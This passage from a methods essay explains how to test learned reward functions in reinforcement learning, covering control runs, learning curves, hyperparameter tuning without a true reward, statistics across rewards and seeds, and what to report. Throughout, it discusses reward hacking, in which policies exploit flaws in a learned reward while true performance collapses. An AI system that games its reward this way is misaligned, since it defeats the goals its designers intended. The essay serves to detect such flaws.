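An experimenter who ran only PPO would conclude that training had failed, and one who ran only SAC would conclude that the reward was nearly perfect. The run with the bonus shows that the reward ranks a very bad policy far above the reference. That run also has the highest learned return, so its true return is the best available guide to how the learned reward's optimal policy would perform. The average true return of the three runs is 53, which isn't representative of any of them.

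The learned return in the last row should exclude the exploration bonus, which isn't part of the learned reward. Each optimizer also needs its own control runs on the true reward, because an algorithm that fails there adds little to the panel. Saving the episodes with the highest learned return from every run also helps, because they can reveal a flaw that the agent stumbled on once but never learned to repeat.

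Each run should produce a curve of both returns against training steps instead of a single final score. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) suggests checking the learning curve to see what an experiment measures. If the curve is still rising, the experiment measures early learning, and if it has been flat for many steps, it measures final performance. In a retraining test, this check has to use the learned return, because the true return may be flat for a while and then collapse when the policy discovers an exploit.

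The curve should also continue past the number of steps the sampler used. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* extends its curves this way, which revealed the decline in the glucose task.

A smaller choice, whether to fix the number of training steps or episodes, also affects these curves. Patterson and colleagues prefer to fix steps, because an agent with longer episodes gets more experience from the same number of episodes. If episodes were fixed, a learned reward that encourages the agent to prolong them would also give it extra training.

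The other choice is the cutoff, the number of steps after which the experimenter ends an unfinished episode. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, with cutoffs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Shorter cutoffs made the algorithm look better and more consistent because a stuck agent lost less per episode. A short cutoff in a retraining test could therefore make a policy that never finishes the task look only slightly worse than one that does.

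### Tuning without the true reward

Someone who uses a learned reward in practice has no true reward to guide the choice of learning rate or stopping point. If the experimenter chooses these by true return, the test uses information that the learned reward didn't provide.

The stopping point is the clearest example. Suppose a policy's true return rises to 85 after 200,000 steps and then falls to 40 as the policy learns to exploit the reward. An experimenter who watches the true return can stop at 200,000 steps and report 85. A user who has only the learned reward would see it still rising, keep training, and end up with 40.

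Picking the best of many runs has a similar effect even if the settings make no difference. If true returns vary randomly between runs with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 30, the best of ten runs will score about 86 on average.

Choosing which learned reward to test can also leak information about the true reward. Gleave and colleagues acknowledged that keeping the best of five AIRL runs, as judged by true return, biased AIRL's results upward. AIRL still did worse than the other methods, so the bias can't explain that result. If AIRL had done slightly better than the others, the comparison would have been hard to trust.

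Tuning on control runs with the true reward is less direct, but it still uses information about the task. It can also put the learned reward at a disadvantage, because the best settings for one reward may be poor for another. If a laboratory tunes its learning rate for an old reward and then tests a new reward with values 100 times as large, the new reward may fail only because of the difference in scale. McKinney and colleagues normalized their learned rewards partly so that one set of hyperparameters would work for all of them.

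A fairer procedure gives every learned reward the same number of candidate settings and chooses among them by learned return, which a real user could also do. The experimenter then trains new policies with the chosen settings and different seeds, and reports only those runs. Patterson and colleagues recommend a two-stage procedure like this for comparing algorithms. They also advise checking whether the best setting is at the edge of the range tried, because if it is, a better one may lie outside.

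Some settings, such as the discount factor, change what the policy tries to maximize. To choose between such settings, testers should calculate every policy's learned return in the same way, whatever discount factor the policy trained with.

Choosing training settings by learned return strengthens the optimization, so it tends to expose flaws in the reward. This is appropriate for testing whether the reward would succeed with an ideal optimizer. A team that only wants to know how a reward will work with its existing code should use its usual settings without tuning them.

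### Ten rewards and five policies each

Running the same reward learning method twice gives two different rewards, and training twice on one reward gives two different policies. McKinney and colleagues dealt with both in HalfCheetah by learning ten rewards for each amount of sampler training and training five policies on each reward. The resulting 50 runs for each amount are not independent evidence about the method, because if one reward is bad, all five policies trained on it will probably do badly.

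Suppose the rewards differ in quality with a standard deviation of 20 points, and policies trained on the same reward differ with a standard deviation of 30. The standard error of the overall average is

√(20²/10 + 30²/50) = √(40 + 18) = 7.6

An experimenter who treats the 50 runs as independent would calculate √((20² + 30²)/50) = 5.1 instead, which is a third too small. The simplest way to get the right answer is to average the results of the five policies for each reward and analyze only the ten averages. A 95 percent confidence interval then extends 2.26 standard errors, or about 17 points, either way, compared with about 10 points under the mistaken calculation. McKinney and colleagues show 90 percent confidence bands around their averages but do not explain whether the bands allow for this grouping.

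Training more policies per reward would help only a little, because the standard error could not fall below 20/√10, or 6.3, even with an unlimited number of policies. Learning 50 rewards and training one policy on each would lower it to 5.1, but the experimenter could not tell how much of the variation came from the rewards and how much from the seeds.

Learning a reward usually costs more than training one more policy on it, since it may require new human data. By a standard result from survey statistics, the most efficient number of policies per reward is

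(seed spread / reward spread) × √(cost of a reward / cost of a policy)

If learning a reward takes four times the resources of training a policy, the best number of policies per reward is 1.5 × 2 = 3. With about the same resources as ten rewards with five policies each, an experimenter could learn 13 rewards and train three policies on each, which would lower the standard error from 7.6 to 7.3. This improvement is small, so the exact division matters much less than having more than a few rewards.

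The control runs also add uncertainty. Ten runs on the true reward with a seed spread of 30 have a standard error of 9.5. The difference between the control and the learned rewards has a standard error of √(7.6² + 9.5²), or 12.2, and most of that comes from the control.

The right calculation also depends on the claim. If the claim is about one frozen reward, only the variation between seeds matters, and five policies give a standard error of 30/√5, or 13.4. A claim about the method that produced the reward requires repeating the whole procedure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* made its main comparison with three seeds and later added six more. Each seed is an independent run of the whole procedure, including preference collection, so the confidence intervals from all nine apply to the method.

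### Rare failures and trimmed averages

An average can also hide important differences between runs. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents on Mountain Car with deep Q-learning (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. The average return was about −425, but most agents got about −450 and some got about −250, so hardly any were close to the average. In another task, PuddleWorld, about 5 percent of DQN runs failed badly. The chance that ten runs include no such failure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so an experimenter with ten runs would usually overestimate the average and underestimate the variation. Patterson and colleagues needed about 20 runs on PuddleWorld for accurate confidence intervals and about 30 for an accurate average.

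The bootstrap is the recommended default for calculating confidence intervals. It draws many new samples from the runs, with replacement, and measures how much the average varies across those samples. When several policies are trained on each reward, the bootstrap should draw rewards, keeping all of each reward's policies together, because drawing individual runs would wrongly treat runs that share a reward as independent.

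A confidence interval shrinks as runs accumulate because it describes uncertainty about the average. Patterson and colleagues also suggest reporting a tolerance interval, which estimates the range that contains, say, 90 percent of the policies that training would produce. This range doesn't shrink to zero width, so it is more useful to someone who will train only one policy.

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues proposed using the interquartile mean for experiments with few runs. It drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses nine seeds, so it drops the two best and two worst results and averages the middle five.

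The interquartile mean is more stable than an ordinary mean, but it is risky in a retraining test. In the earlier example of nine runs in which only one found the flaw, the interquartile mean would be 90 instead of the ordinary mean of 81, because trimming removes the only run that exposed the flaw. Patterson and colleagues make a similar objection about DQN's failures, and they consider the interquartile mean most useful for combining results from many environments, some of them trivial or nearly impossible. The safest choice is to plot every run.

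### What the controls cost

Gleave and colleagues report that training one policy with PPO for a million steps in PointMass, a very simple task in which an agent moves along a line, took 16 minutes and 23 seconds on a workstation. At that rate, fifty runs would take about 14 hours, one after another. Using three optimizers of similar speed, each with fifty runs and ten control runs, would take 180 runs and about 49 hours. That is manageable for PointMass, but doing the same with a large language model would take far too much computation.

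The experimenter should therefore start by recording the learned return and scoring an existing reference policy by both rewards, since neither requires extra training. If the first new policy earns more learned reward than the reference but far less true reward, the learned reward is flawed, and showing this doesn't require a panel of optimizers. The experimenter only has to run enough episodes with both policies to be sure of the differences.

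Supporting a claim that a reward is good takes the most compute, because any additional optimizer, seed or training step might reveal a flaw. When compute is limited, one long run with wide exploration is probably more useful than several more seeds of an optimizer that has already produced similar results.

### When there is no true reward

Part of the test still works when nobody can write down the true reward. An experimenter can still compare how much learned reward the new policy and a reference policy earn. If the new policy earns less, the experimenter can conclude that training failed to optimize the learned reward.

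Showing that the learned reward is at fault requires judging which of the two policies is better, but not measuring their true returns numerically. People can watch pairs of episodes, one from each policy, without being told which is which. If they prefer the reference policy in 70 of 100 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 61 to 79 percent, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance. If they prefer the reference policy yet the new policy has the higher learned return, the learned reward probably ranks the two wrongly.

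This method has two weaknesses. Judges may share the mistakes of the people whose preferences trained the reward, so it's better to use different judges and give them more time or information. Counting preferences also ignores how serious the failures are. A driving policy that is slightly smoother than the reference in 95 percent of episodes and crashes in the other 5 percent would win 95 percent of comparisons, so judges should also rate the severity of any failures.

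The control is harder to replace. A reward fitted to a much larger set of human data can stand in for the true reward, as Gleave and colleagues suggest for benchmarks. Otherwise, the experimenter can run the optimizer in the same environment on a different task whose reward is easy to write, such as driving to a given point. Success would show that the code and settings work, but the intended task may be harder.

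### What to report

A report of a retraining test should state:

- the full optimizer, including the algorithm, hyperparameters, network, number of steps, exploration method, starting policy, reward normalization and episode cutoff;
- how many settings, stopping points and learned rewards the experimenters tried, and whether they chose among them by learned or true return;
- the true returns of control runs on the true reward, in the same environment and with the same optimizer;
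- the learned and true returns of every new policy and of at least one reference policy;
- curves of both returns against training steps, continuing until the learned return has leveled off;
- separate results for each optimizer, including one that explores widely;
- the number of learned rewards, the number of policies trained on each, and whether the error bars describe one reward or the method;
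- where the true returns came from, and whether that source could share the learned reward's errors.
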